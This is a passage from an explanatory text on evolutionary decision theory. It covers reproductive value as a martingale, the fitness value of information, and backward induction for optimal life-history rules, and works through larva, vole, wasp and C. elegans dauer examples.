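The weights in the average are proportions of deciding animals, which can differ from proportions of places. Suppose 20 of every 100 places are rich and hold 40 larvae each, while the 80 poor places hold 10 each. Then 800 larvae are in rich places and 800 in poor ones, which gives the equal weights of the example. Weighting by places instead would make committing worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0, so the cautious form would appear better. But larvae without a cue would be worth 1.5 each if they took the cautious form and 1.75 if they committed.

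The average includes only animals that live long enough to make the decision. If half the larvae in poor places die before then, two-thirds of those left are in rich places, and committing is worth 2.17. Survival is therefore evidence that a larva is in a rich place, even if it can't smell anything.

Bayes' rule shows how a cue changes the weights:

$$P(\text{rich} \mid \text{cue}) = \frac{P(\text{rich})\,P(\text{cue} \mid \text{rich})}{P(\text{rich})\,P(\text{cue} \mid \text{rich}) + P(\text{poor})\,P(\text{cue} \mid \text{poor})}.$$

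The numerator is the proportion of all deciding larvae that are in rich places and receive the cue, and the denominator is the proportion that receive the cue anywhere. For a "rich" cue in the example, this gives 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

The result equals the accuracy of the cue only because the larvae are evenly divided between the two kinds of place. Suppose instead that 200 of 1,000 deciding larvae are in rich places. Of these, 160 smell "rich", but so do 160 of the 800 larvae in poor places. A larva that smells "rich" then has only an even chance of being in a rich place. Committing is worth 1.75 to it, compared with 2.5 when the larvae were evenly divided, although the cue is equally accurate.

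### How value changes when news arrives

A larva that has not yet smelled the cue has a value of 2.0. Its value rises to 2.5 if it smells "rich" and falls to 1.5 if it smells "poor". The two cues are equally likely, so the average stays at 2.0. A larva that commits after a "rich" cue may later find out where it is. Its value then becomes 3 in four cases out of five and 0.5 in the fifth, so the average is still 2.5.

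Reproductive value is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value, given everything known now, equals its present value. This is because it already averages over all the information that might arrive. If larvae with the same information could expect to gain value over the next hour, the value assigned to them now would be too low. Avery compares a worm's value to the price of a share, which is an estimate of future growth and can change suddenly when news arrives.

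An animal's survival or death is also new information about its value. Larvae that survive become more valuable as they approach adulthood, but those that die lose all their value, so the martingale property still holds. In the earlier example, a juvenile worth 1 has a one in four chance of becoming an adult worth 4 and is otherwise dead within the year, so its expected value after a year is still 1. For an adult, one also has to include the value of any offspring born in the meantime, and in a growing population one has to divide by $g$ at every step.

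The value before the cue must account for how the larva will use the cue. A larva that cannot smell the cue has a reproductive value of 1.75, and one that can has a value of 2.0. This difference is between two kinds of larva, so it does not violate the martingale property. The property also assumes that animals forget nothing. If a larva smelled a cue but forgot which one before making its choice, its value would return to an average over both cues. Once the larva has developed, its form can serve as a memory, because under the best rule only larvae that smelled "rich" develop the committed form.

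### Whether information changes an animal's true value

Under Avery's definition, a worm's value can change even though nothing has happened to the worm or its surroundings. A starving larva has a very low value, but it rises abruptly when the larva smells food nearby. In one of his examples, an L2 about to moult is worth 2 dauers if it knows conditions are good and nothing if it knows they are bad. If it doesn't know, and good and bad conditions are equally likely, it is worth 1 dauer.

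Avery argues that optimal decisions have to maximise the value that depends on information, whatever one calls it. Readers who prefer to say that the worm's true value stays the same and only the estimate changes can substitute "expected value" or "estimated value" wherever he writes "value".

His reply is enough for working out decision rules, but it leaves open what the true value would be. It could be the value of the animal's actual state, such as 0.5 for a larva that has committed in a poor place. But that is also an average, because larvae in the same state have different luck. If the true value also took all future luck into account, it would be the animal's actual number of descendants. Averaging was needed because of that number, which eventually becomes either zero or the whole population in a finite population where each animal has one parent.

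Which value to use depends on the decision it is meant to guide. A conservationist who knows that a committed larva is in a poor place, and is deciding whether to move it, should value it at 0.5 if it stays there. In a rule for what larvae do after a "rich" cue, the right value of committing is 2.5. Both figures are averages over real animals, and neither requires a larva to have beliefs or make estimates.

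Information can also change what happens to an animal. A larva that smells food can move towards it. In the example, a larva in a poor place that smells "poor" takes the cautious form, worth 1.5. Without the cue, it would have committed and been worth 0.5.

### What a cue is worth

*The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) describes a standard way in decision theory to measure a cue's value, as the highest average fitness an animal can achieve with the cue minus the highest it can achieve without it. With reproductive value as the measure, the cue in the example is worth 2.0 − 1.75 = 0.25 newborns, and full knowledge is worth 0.5. These are also the largest losses of reproductive value worth accepting to obtain the cue or full knowledge.

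What a cue is worth depends on the proportion of larvae in rich places, even if its accuracy stays at 80 per cent:

| Larvae in rich places | Best average without the cue | Best average with the cue | Best average with full knowledge | Worth of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 1.50 | 1.86 | 2.10 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
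| 80% | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.70 | 0 |

When 10 per cent of larvae are in rich places, even a larva that smells a "rich" cue has only a 31 per cent chance of being in one. Committing is then worth 1.27, so the cautious form is better whichever cue the larva smells. When 80 per cent are in rich places, committing is better after either cue. The cue affects the best choice only if the proportion in rich places is between about 14 and 73 per cent, and it is worth most at 40 per cent, where the two forms are equally good without it. More generally, acquiring information is valuable only when it leads to changes in behaviour that increase fitness (Eliassen 2009). *A general expression for the reproductive value of information* (2016) gives a formula for this value that applies to parental care and to other decisions in a variety of species.

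Measures of information that ignore its uses can therefore be misleading. Mutual information, a measure from communication theory, is the amount by which a cue reduces uncertainty. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues note that by this measure, the time of sunrise on Mars is as informative as the time of sunrise on Earth. They compare mutual information with the gain in average fitness, using an organism with two possible forms. One form has a fitness of 5 in the first of two environments and 1 in the second. The other has fitnesses of 1 and 3. A perfect cue reduces uncertainty most when the environments are equally likely, and it then raises average fitness by 1. It raises average fitness most, by 1.33, when the first environment has a probability of one in three.

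More recent work has looked at when the two measures agree. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) models organisms that can be dormant or proliferate in an environment that switches between two states. Fitness, on a suitable scale, rises with mutual information as long as the overall frequencies of the two variables stay fixed. This is expected, because with two states and fixed frequencies, only the strength of the association can vary. In the example from Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues, however, the frequency of the environments varies. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review, points out that the value of a cue can also depend on the animal's own condition. If an organism needs several nutrients that cannot replace one another, the benefit of sensing each one depends on the organism's current state.

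### Whether ignorance can pay

If an animal loses nothing by getting information, the information can't lower the best average value it can achieve, because the animal can always ignore it. Field and Bonsall (2017), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, give a proof they credit to McNamara and Dall. It starts with the action that is best without the cue. If an animal takes that action whatever the cue, its average value stays the same, because the probabilities after each cue average out to the original ones. The best action after each cue is at least as good as that one, so choosing it can't lower the average. In the example, committing is worth 2.5 after a "rich" cue and 1.0 after a "poor" one, which averages 1.75. Switching to the cautious form after a "poor" cue raises the average to 2.0.

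The result applies only to the best rule, so an animal with a poor rule can still do worse by responding to a cue than by ignoring it. Suppose that larvae evolved where half of them were in rich places and now live where only 10 per cent are. If they still commit whenever they smell "rich", they average 1.44, less than the 1.5 they would get by ignoring the cue. McNamara and colleagues give a real example of a rule that fails outside its usual conditions. Birds often prefer to incubate the largest egg, which probably works well in the wild, but in experiments they will try to incubate objects too big to be eggs. In a general theory of decisions, *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) finds a related pattern, in which perception can have negative value only when it is not combined with prediction.

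Field and Bonsall's main argument for ignorance is that collecting information takes resources such as energy and time. They subtract an amount $c$ from the value of every action that the animal takes after collecting information, so if the information was already worth nothing, the animal loses $c$ by collecting it. They give two basic cases in which information is worth nothing. In one, only a single action gives the animal any reproductive value, and in the other, the animal can only ever make one observation. Their other cases combine these. The first and last rows of the table fall outside all of these cases. Both forms have value there and larvae can smell either cue, but the cue is worth nothing because the same form is always best.

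An animal also does better without a useful cue if collecting it reduces reproductive value by more than using it adds. If collecting the cue in the table took away 0.1 newborns, it would be worth collecting if 40 or 50 per cent of larvae were in rich places, but not if 20 per cent were. None of this contradicts the result about free information.

A second argument in the same paper is meant to apply even when information is free. Field and Bonsall compare an animal's value before and after it makes an observation. If the changes are skewed, with a few large gains and many small losses, the typical change may be negative even though the average is positive. They conclude that in that case an animal using a rule of thumb would not benefit from collecting information.

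This argument is wrong because a cue can lower a larva's expected value without harming it. Suppose that 45 per cent of larvae are in rich places. Then 53 per cent smell "poor", and their expected value drops from 1.63 to 1.5, so the typical change is a loss. But these larvae were no better off before they smelled the cue, and if they ignored it and committed, they would be worth only 0.92. The cue raises the average over all larvae from 1.63 to 1.93.

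Free information can also leave most animals worse off by leading them to gamble. Suppose a cue leads larvae to give up a form with a reproductive value of 1 for a form that has a one in ten chance of being worth 20 and is otherwise worth 0. Nine in ten larvae do worse, but the average rises to 2. If the larvae's outcomes are independent, the rule of following the cue spreads, because selection depends on the average outcome rather than the typical one.

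Field and Bonsall suggest that sleeping animals may respond so little to their surroundings because paying attention is wasteful when conditions are constant and the best action is to stay still. Biologists usually assume that sleep serves some vital function that requires this disconnection, but they propose that the disconnection may have come first. Disconnecting would only work if the quiet period were predictable, since a sleeping animal might not notice a predator arriving.

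Field and Bonsall cite a review in which all but one of the species tested in simple environments behaved as Bayes' rule predicts, while animals in complex environments did not. The review's explanation was that complex environments make it harder or slower to learn how common different conditions are. Field and Bonsall suggest that the drawbacks of collecting information there may also outweigh the benefits, and they call for experiments to test this.

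## Finding the best rule by working backwards

The larva in the last section chose once between two forms. Most animals make a series of choices, and the best early choice depends on what they will do later. Modellers therefore solve the last decision first, because no later choice affects it, and then work back to the one before. This is backward induction, the core of a family of methods called dynamic programming.

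### The procedure

A modeller starts by listing the states, what an animal knows in each, the actions it can take, and the probability of each outcome of each action. An action can be a way of growing. In *Phenotypic plasticity as a state-dependent life-history decision*, Houston and McNamara (1992) apply this approach to how one genotype can produce different forms in different environments. They treat the response to the environment as an inherited rule and look for the best rule.

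The modeller then picks a final time $T$ and gives each state a value at that time. In a model of a bird's winter, $T$ might be the first day of spring, and the value of each level of energy reserves might be the number of young a bird with those reserves can expect to raise.

The last decision now requires only an average. For each action open to an animal in a given state, one averages the final values over the possible outcomes, counting death as zero, and adds the value of any offspring produced during the step. The best action is the one with the highest total, and that total is the value of the state just before the last decision. These values then serve as the final values for the decision before it, and so on back to the start:

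$$V(x,t) = \max_u \big\{\, B(x,t,u) + E_u[\,V(X_{t+1},\,t+1)\,] \,\big\}.$$

Here $x$ is the animal's state at time $t$ and $u$ is an action. $B$ is the expected value of the offspring the animal produces during the step, and $E_u$ averages over the states $X_{t+1}$ that the action may lead to. In a growing population, one also divides by $g$ at every step. This is the same recursion that gave the value of each state under a fixed rule, except for the choice of the best action.

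The best actions for all states and times make up the decision rule. Finding them by backward induction takes far less work than comparing whole rules. With 75 states and two actions in each, there are about 4 × 10²² possible rules, even if an animal in a given state does the same thing at every time step. Backward induction over 1,000 steps needs only 75,000 comparisons between two actions.

Averaging over outcomes assumes that each individual's risk is independent. Conditions that fluctuate for the whole population can require a different calculation. McNamara (2000) considers such conditions in *A classification of dynamic optimization problems in fluctuating environments*.

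### One currency for food, danger and breeding

A hungry vole under cover can stay there or come out for food and perhaps meet a hawk. The food supplies energy and the hawk threatens death, which have no unit in common. But both affect how many descendants the vole can expect, so McNamara and colleagues compare them by their effects on reproductive value. If the vole dies with probability $z$ when it comes out, it should do so when

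$$V_{\text{fed}} - V_{\text{unfed}} > z\,V_{\text{fed}}.$$

The left-hand side is what the food is worth to a vole that survives. The right-hand side is the chance of death multiplied by what a fed vole would lose by dying.

Suppose the food raises a thin vole's reproductive value from 2 to 5 and a fat vole's from 8 to 8.5, and that coming out to eat carries a 10 per cent risk of death. The thin vole should come out, because its gain of 3 exceeds its expected loss of 0.5. The fat vole would gain only 0.5 against an expected loss of 0.85, so it should stay under cover. The thin vole should accept any risk below 60 per cent, and the fat one any risk below about 6 per cent. Breeding can be compared in the same way, because offspring also have reproductive values.

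McNamara and Houston argued in 1986 that any evolutionary explanation of behaviour needs a "common currency" for costs and benefits. The philosopher Spurrett notes that this resembles an argument that an animal's mind must represent competing resources on a single scale. But the evolutionary argument is about what a modeller needs to find the best rule. A vole could follow that rule without such a scale if its fear of hawks weakened with hunger.

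### Feeding or hiding

Consider a young animal that has two steps left in which to grow. At each step it can feed in the open, which adds one unit to its size, or hide, which adds nothing. At size 1, it survives a step of feeding with probability 0.8 and a step of hiding with probability 0.95. At size 2, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.97. After the last step, animals of sizes 1, 2 and 3 have reproductive values of 1, 2 and 2.1. The animal produces no offspring during these steps, so $B$ is zero.

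| Decision | Size | Value of feeding | Value of hiding | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.60 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | Feed |
| Last | 2 | 0.9 × 2.1 = 1.89 | 0.97 × 2 = 1.94 | Hide |
| One step earlier | 1 | 0.8 × 1.94 = 1.552 | 0.95 × 1.60 = 1.52 | Feed |

At the last step, a size-1 animal should feed because growing doubles its value. A size-2 animal should hide because growing would add only 0.1 to its value, which isn't worth the extra danger of feeding. One step earlier, feeding is also better for a size-1 animal, but only slightly. If it hides first, it will feed at the last step, so either way it feeds once at size 1 and hides once. If it feeds first, it hides at size 2, when hiding is safer.

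Finding the best first choice depends on getting the later one right. If a modeller assumed that animals always feed at the last step, a size-2 animal would seem to be worth 1.89 instead of 1.94, and feeding at the first step would seem to be worth 0.8 × 1.89 = 1.512. Since hiding is worth 1.52, the modeller would wrongly conclude that the animal should hide at the first step.

Running the rule forwards checks the calculation and predicts what an observer would see. Of 1,000 animals that start at size 1, 800 survive feeding and 776 of those survive hiding. Each survivor has a reproductive value of 2, so the total is 1,552, or 1.552 per starting animal, which matches the backward calculation. *Disposable Soma Theory and the Evolution of Maternal Effects on Ageing* describes the same two stages, backward iteration to find the best decisions and then forward simulation to generate predictions,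 in a model whose state includes a juvenile's developmental time.

### Why the final values are circular

The example took the final values as given. In nature, a size-2 animal is worth twice as much as a size-1 animal because of what it and its descendants do afterwards. Those descendants inherit the rule that the modeller is trying to find, so the values depend on the rule, and the modeller needs the values to find it.

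Mangel, Rosenheim and Adler (1994), in *Clutch size, offspring performance, and intergenerational fitness*, show how much this can matter. They model a parasitic wasp that reproduces without males and lays a single clutch of eggs in a host. When more young share a host, each is less likely to survive, and the surviving daughters are smaller and carry fewer eggs. The model combines measurements of the wasp *Aphytis lingnanensis* with an assumed survival curve.

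| Eggs in clutch | Surviving daughters | Eggs each daughter carries | Relative value of each daughter | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 17 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 13 | 1 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 9 | 1 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 3.21 | 5 | 1 | 3.21 |
| 5 | 3.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best clutch size is four. A clutch of five produces the most daughters, but they have no eggs to lay. A clutch of two gives the surviving daughters the most eggs in total, 24.7, but a daughter with five eggs can lay a clutch of four just as well as a daughter with 17 can, so the extra eggs add nothing to a daughter's value.

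To find this answer, Mangel and colleagues first value each daughter at the number of surviving offspring she could produce, and find the best clutch using those values. They use that clutch to calculate new values for the daughters, and keep recalculating the clutch and the values in turn until the answers stop changing. Each round adds a generation, so the number of descendants keeps growing and the values would never settle without rescaling. They therefore divide all the values by that of a reference state in every round, which leaves the ratios between states unchanged.

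They also model wasps that can lay several clutches in environments where hosts are either common or scarce. A mother should lay larger clutches if her daughters will live where hosts are scarce. Her daughters will then be smaller and carry fewer eggs, but they are unlikely to find enough hosts to run out of eggs. *Incorporating effects of age on energy dynamics predicts nonlinear maternal allocation patterns* (2022) looks at how much of her reserves a tsetse fly mother should give each offspring. The best rule maximises the reproductive success of her distant descendants, and it depends on her reserves and age.

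### The rule with the highest growth rate

McNamara (1991), in *Optimal life histories*, gave a general solution to the circularity. For a fixed rule, the values satisfy the eigenvector equation described earlier. McNamara's equation lets the animal choose the best action in each state:

$$g^* v_j = \max_u \sum_i v_i\, a_{ij}(u).$$

Here $a_{ij}(u)$ is the projection matrix entry $a_{ij}$ when animals in state $j$ take action $u$. If the best rule's matrix is primitive, as defined earlier, then $g^*$ is the highest growth factor any rule can achieve. The rule that achieves it takes the maximising action in every state. The equation determines the values and the rule together.

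To solve it, one starts with any reasonable values and applies backward induction over many steps, rescaling the values along the way. The earlier juvenile and adult example shows how this works. A juvenile becomes an adult with probability 0.25 and otherwise dies. Suppose an adult can breed heavily, producing 2 juveniles and surviving with probability 0.5, or lightly, producing 1 juvenile and surviving with probability 0.8. The calculation starts by giving adults and juveniles the same value. Each row of the table is one step back, with the values rescaled so that a juvenile is worth 1.

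| Round | Adult's value before | Worth of heavy breeding | Worth of light breeding | Adult's value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.80 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.00 | 9.00 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 3.60 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 4.31 |
| 4 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 4.45 | 4.13 |
| 5 | 4.13 | 4.06 | 4.30 | 4.17 |
| Long run | 4.16 | 4.08 | 4.33 | 4.16 |

In the first round, heavy breeding appears better because the starting values make a surviving adult worth no more than a juvenile. From the second round on, light breeding is better, and an adult's value settles at 4.16 times a juvenile's. The growth factor is 1.040, compared with 1 if all adults breed heavily.

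McNamara and colleagues also give a quick test for any proposed rule. One calculates the reproductive values that result from following the rule, then checks whether a different action in any state would do better by those values. Under heavy breeding, an adult is worth 4 juveniles. By those values, breeding lightly is worth 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2, so heavy breeding fails the test. Light breeding passes because, by its own values, it is worth 4.33 and heavy breeding is worth 4.08.

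A population can't grow by 4 per cent a year forever. Suppose that light breeding spreads and crowding then reduces juvenile survival until growth stops. Growth stops when a juvenile's chance of becoming an adult falls to 0.20, and an adult is then worth 5 juveniles. Heavy breeding would be worth 4.5, so light breeding is still best. If crowding affected adults instead, we would have to repeat the comparison with the new survival rates.

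### Why the best rule maximises value in every state

The test works because improving the action in a single state improves the whole rule. Suppose a few light breeders appear among heavy breeders, and we value them as we would heavy breeders, at 1 for a juvenile and 4 for an adult. Over a year, a juvenile's expected contribution stays at 1, while an adult's rises from 4 to 4.2. Their total value therefore grows in every year in which some of them are adults. In their long-run mix of juveniles and adults, it grows by 4.0 per cent a year, the same growth rate that the matrix gives.

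The same argument applies to any number of states. If a different action in some state would lead to a higher value, animals that take it gain value faster whenever they are in that state, and lose nothing in the others. So a rule cannot have the highest growth rate if it could be improved in any state its carriers reach. But the actions it specifies for states they never reach do not affect growth, so selection cannot improve them. Behaviour in a situation a species has never met is therefore a poor test of the theory.

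Biologists had debated the link between reproductive value and fitness before McNamara's paper. Schaffer (1974), in *Selection for Optimal Life Histories*, concluded that at each age, the best life history maximises the sum of present fecundity and expected later contributions. In 1979 he tested the claim that maximising reproductive value also maximises fitness, and found that it holds if young become independent before their parent's next breeding season. If care lasts longer, the calculation must also include the survival of earlier young, because they may die if the parent does.

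Suppose a mother will have a reproductive value of 3 next year if she survives. A large effort now would produce young worth a total of 2, and she would survive with probability 0.5. A small effort would produce young worth 1, and she would survive with probability 0.75. The large effort is worth 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 and the small one 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.25, so the large effort is better. But if she also has a yearling that will be worth 3 if the mother survives but will die if she doesn't, the totals become 5.0 and 5.5, and the small effort is better. The modeller can allow for this by including dependent young in the mother's state.

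Caswell (1980), in *On the Equivalence of Maximizing Reproductive Value and Maximizing Fitness*, raised a broader objection. He compared how fitness and reproductive value respond to small changes in a life history, and concluded that the best life history maximises the reproductive value of every age class only under special conditions linking survival and fecundity at different ages. He thought these conditions were not obvious and that the data then available did not support them.

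McNamara's result avoids this problem by assuming that the action an animal takes in a given state affects only what happens next from that state. If heavy breeding at age two also lowers fecundity at age four, age alone doesn't describe the animal's state well enough, and the description must also include something like body condition.

A developmental choice can affect an organism at every later age. Suppose a larva can take one of two forms, and one form produces a weaker adult but is much more likely to survive to adulthood. That form may be the better choice even though it lowers the larva's reproductive value as an adult, because the best rule maximises reproductive value at the time of the choice, not at each later age separately.

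### Including what the animal knows

The recursion assigns an action to each state, so it assumes the animal can tell which state it is in. If it can't, the modeller replaces the hidden part of the state with what the animal's information implies about it. For the larva that may be in a rich or a poor place, this is the proportion $p$ in rich places among larvae with the same history of cues. Modellers often call $p$ the animal's belief.

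In the earlier larva example, the committed form was worth 3 in a rich place and 0.5 in a poor one, and the cautious form was worth 1.5 in both. Half of the larvae were in rich places, and the cue was 80 per cent accurate. Now suppose a larva can wait for a cue up to twice before it has to choose. It survives each wait with probability 0.9, its place doesn't change, and the errors in the two cues are independent.

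Working backwards starts with larvae that have already smelled one cue. After a "rich" cue, $p$ is 0.8 and committing is worth 2.5. A second "poor" cue would bring $p$ back to 0.5, where committing is still the better choice, so the second cue can't change what the larva does. Waiting for it would be worth only 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25.

After a "poor" cue, $p$ is 0.2 and the cautious form is worth 1.5. The next cue would be "rich" in 32 per cent of cases, which would raise $p$ to 0.5 and make committing worth 1.75. The average after the second cue would be 1.58, but the risk of waiting reduces it to 1.42, which is less than 1.5, so these larvae should also choose at once.

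At the start, a larva that waits will have a value of either 2.5 or 1.5 after the first cue. The average is 2.0, or 1.8 after allowing for the risk of waiting. Committing immediately is worth 1.75, so the best rule is to wait for one cue and then choose. If larvae survived each wait with probability 0.97, those that smelled "poor" should wait for a second cue, which would be worth 1.53. Those that smelled "rich" should still commit at once.

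The number $p$ is enough to summarise the larva's history here because two larvae with the same $p$ have the same prospects. If the cues differed in accuracy, $p$ would change by a different amount after each. If places could change from rich to poor, $p$ would also change while the larva waited. *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain during dieting* (2016) presents a foraging model with incomplete information. Its rule uses three state variables, including energy reserves, but not a fourth that the animal does not directly know.

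In all these calculations, the outcome of an action does not depend on what other animals do. When it does, the modeller looks for the best rule for one animal, given how the rest of the population behaves, as *A mate to die for?* does for male spiders. The modeller must then check whether the rest of the population would follow the same rule.

### Rules that stop changing with time

Near the end of a model, the best action often depends on how much time is left, but further back it often depends only on the state. McNamara and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, the ratios between the values of different states approach limits that don't depend on the final values, so the best rule stops changing from one step to the next.

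*Matrix methods for stochastic dynamic programming in ecology and evolutionary biology* (Reimer, Mangel and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an animal that has five possible levels of energy reserves and tries to survive a non-breeding season. Each day it can use a safe patch, with a 0.4 chance of finding food and a 1 per cent risk of death, or a dangerous patch, with a 0.8 chance of finding food and a risk of death of about 11 per cent. These risks apply whether or not it finds food. It also starves if it finds no food when its reserves are at the lowest level.

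Reimer and colleagues calculated the long-run daily survival under each of the 32 rules that depend only on reserves. The best rule uses the dangerous patch at the two lowest reserve levels and the safe patch otherwise. Under this rule, 97 per cent of the animals survive each day, compared with 94 per cent if they always use the safe patch and 89 per cent if they always use the dangerous one. Over 30 days, about 40 per cent survive under the best rule, compared with 16 per cent in the safe patch alone. Backward induction led to the same rule.

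Five other rules came within 1 per cent of the best daily survival. All use the safe patch at the two highest levels but differ at the lower ones. Reimer and colleagues point out that uncertainty about the model and its numbers may make such rules impossible to tell apart. An animal that departs slightly from the calculated rule may therefore do just as well.

### Common faults

Final values chosen for convenience can cause trouble. If all living animals in the feeding example had the same final value, as if only survival mattered, both sizes would hide at the last two steps, and a size-1 animal would not grow during them. With more time left, the greater safety of being larger outweighs the danger of feeding. If size-3 animals survive no better than size-2 animals, a size-1 animal should hide when nine or fewer steps remain and feed when more remain. With ten steps left, feeding is worth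 0.608 and hiding 0.599.

With the original final values, a size-1 animal should feed at every step. The two sets of final values therefore give the same rule far from the end but different rules near it. A modeller can find which decisions depend on the final values by trying other plausible ones. Even decisions far from the end can depend on them. Animals in this example never shrink, so a high enough final value for size 3 would make it worthwhile for size-2 animals to feed at some point, however far away the end is.

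Two published models show why the value assigned at the end of a model needs checking. *Reproductive skipping as an optimal life history strategy*, a model of when female elephant seals should breed, gives every female a value of zero at age 14. A 13-year-old therefore gains nothing by saving energy, which is right only if females do not reproduce from age 14 onward. In *The Dynamics of Honesty*, a model of how animals grow ornaments over 100 periods, the final value depends on the size of the ornament and not on remaining reserves. Energy left over at the end is worth nothing in this model, although a real animal might need it to survive after mating.

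McNamara and Houston (2008), in *Optimal annual routines*, argue that a modeller often can't treat one part of the year in isolation, because an animal's condition carries over from one season to the next. The value of a bird's reserves at the end of winter depends on the breeding season that follows, and the value of its condition after breeding depends on the next winter. The modeller can work backwards through the whole year repeatedly until the relative values at each date are the same from one year to the next.

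Too short a horizon causes similar symptoms. Reimer and colleagues tested this with a model of a parasitic wasp that can either eat a host to gain energy or lay an egg in it. Far from the end, the best rule is to eat when energy reserves are 27 units or less and otherwise to lay. They first stopped the calculation when values changed by less than 0.001 between steps, which happened 391 steps from the end, before the rule had settled. A stricter criterion stopped it at 791 steps, when the rule was correct. Small changes in value can still alter a decision if two actions are nearly equally good, so modellers should also check that the rule stays the same with a longer horizon.

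A grid is too coarse if the steps between states are larger than the changes that matter. Suppose feeding in the earlier example added only 0.4 units of size, but the model allowed only whole sizes. If the computer rounded 1.4 down to 1, feeding would appear to bring no benefit, and the animal would always hide. Interpolating between the final values of 1 and 2 instead gives a size of 1.4 a value of 1.4. At the last step, feeding is worth 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12, compared with 0.95 for hiding, so the animal should feed. The elephant seal model interpolates between body masses 10 kilograms apart.

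Interpolation can also mislead where reproductive value changes abruptly. A bird that needs a certain reserve to survive the night has no reproductive value at dusk if its reserve is just short of that amount. Linear interpolation across this threshold would give the bird some value and make risky foraging look less urgent. The modeller can detect either problem by halving the grid spacing and checking whether the rule changes.

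Finer grids and extra variables both multiply the number of states. The seal model already has 930 combinations of body mass and age, and another variable with ten levels would raise this to 9,300. Modellers therefore have to leave out variables that make little difference to the decision, and check that the rule hardly changes without them.

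## A worked case: the nematode larva that can keep its options open

In the last section, a larva could wait for a cue before choosing its form, at some risk to its life. *C. elegans* larvae face a similar choice. A larva that becomes an L2d can put off deciding whether to become a dauer, but it spends longer growing and may die in the extra time. Avery worked out when this flexibility is worth the delay and the added risk of death.

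### Two forms and two decisions

The worm normally grows through four larval stages before adulthood, L1 to L4, and moults at the end of each. The dauer takes the place of the L3. When conditions improve, the dauer develops into an L4 and then into an adult with roughly normal fertility and lifespan.

A worm becomes a dauer in two steps. Near the end of the L1 stage, it becomes an L2 or an L2d, depending on food and on crowding, which it detects from a pheromone that other worms release. Later, an L2d becomes either an L3 or a dauer. Schaedel, Gerisch and colleagues (2012), in *Hormonal Signal Amplification Mediates Environmental Conditions during Development*, timed these steps by adding pheromone to larval cultures or washing it away at different ages. Larvae stopped responding to added pheromone 18 to 20 hours after hatching, at about the start of the L2 stage. At 33 hours, about halfway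 through the L2d stage, L2d larvae kept in pheromone committed to becoming dauers. But three hours without pheromone committed nearly all younger L2d larvae to reproductive growth, even if the pheromone then returned.

Although an L2d can still take either route, normal worms always become L2s in good conditions. Avery attributes this to the L2d's delay, since an L2d takes 12 to 16 hours to reach the next moult and an L2 takes about 9. He suggests that an L2d needs the extra time to eat, because a dauer lives off its stored fat for months. *Neuronal Activity Regulating the Dauer Entry Decision in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Prakash, Seyedolmohadesin and colleagues, 2026) interprets the delay as a longer period of gathering evidence about food and crowding. Both explanations could be right.

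### What a delay costs

Most of these worms die young. An adult can produce about 300 offspring in the laboratory, and at least eight even without food, because the young hatch inside their mother and eat her. But the worldwide population of these worms cannot have been growing quickly. Avery calculates that the descendants of a single adult weighing 3 millionths of a gram would outweigh the Earth after their population doubled 111 times. The species is at least a million years old, so its population has doubled less than once every 9,000 years on average. In a population that stays the same size, an average of only one of an adult's offspring reaches adulthood, so at least seven in eight must die before then.

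Avery represents this danger by a constant failure rate $\lambda$, the chance per hour of development that a worm dies or stops developing for good. His preferred estimate is 0.042. The chance of completing $h$ hours of development is then

$$P(h) = e^{-\lambda h},$$

which is 0.68 for the 9 hours of an L2 and 0.51 for the 16 hours of the slowest L2d. In a steady-state population, the value of a worm with only one route to adulthood is proportional to its chance of getting there. A delay of 3 hours therefore reduces its value by 12 per cent and a delay of 7 hours by 25 per cent.

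A mutant that always became an L2d would suffer this loss in good conditions and gain nothing in bad ones, where normal worms also become L2d larvae. To make up for a 7-hour delay, having a choice at the end of the stage must multiply the larva's value at that point by at least $e^{7\lambda} = 1.34$.

### Two possible environments

Avery's simplest version has two environments, one good and one bad. A dauer is worth 1 in both. A new L3 is worth $v$ in the good environment and nothing in the bad one, where it always dies without offspring. At the end of the L1 stage, the larva knows only the probability $p$ of the good environment. By the next moult, it will know which environment it is in.

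An L2 becomes an L3 whatever it learns about the environment, so its average value just before that moult is $pv$. An L2d becomes an L3 or a dauer, whichever is worth more, so its value is $\max(1,v)$ in the good environment and 1 in the bad one. The value of each form when the larva chooses between them is its average value before the moult multiplied by its chance of reaching that moult, which is 0.68 for an L2 and 0.51 for an L2d.

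| Case | Chance of good environment | Value of an L3 there | L2 before next moult | L2d before next moult | L2 when choosing | L2d when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| B | ½ | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| C | ⅔ | 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

In case A, the larva already knows what environment it will find, so being able to choose later is worth nothing and the L2 is better. In case B, half of the L2d larvae end up in the bad environment and become dauers worth 1 instead of L3s worth 0. This raises the average value before the moult from 1 to 1.5, which more than makes up for the delay. In case C, the gain from choosing later and the loss from the delay almost exactly cancel.

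In all three cases, an L2 is worth 0.68 dauers and a larva certain to become a dauer would be worth 0.51. A worm that knew only these averages would have to make the same choice in each case, but the best choice is L2 in case A and L2d in case B.

The averages are not enough because an L2d can avoid the worst outcomes. Its value before the moult is the average value of an L3 plus the average amount it saves by becoming a dauer when an L3 would be worth less:

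$$E[\max(1,v)] = E[v] + E[\max(1-v,\,0)].$$

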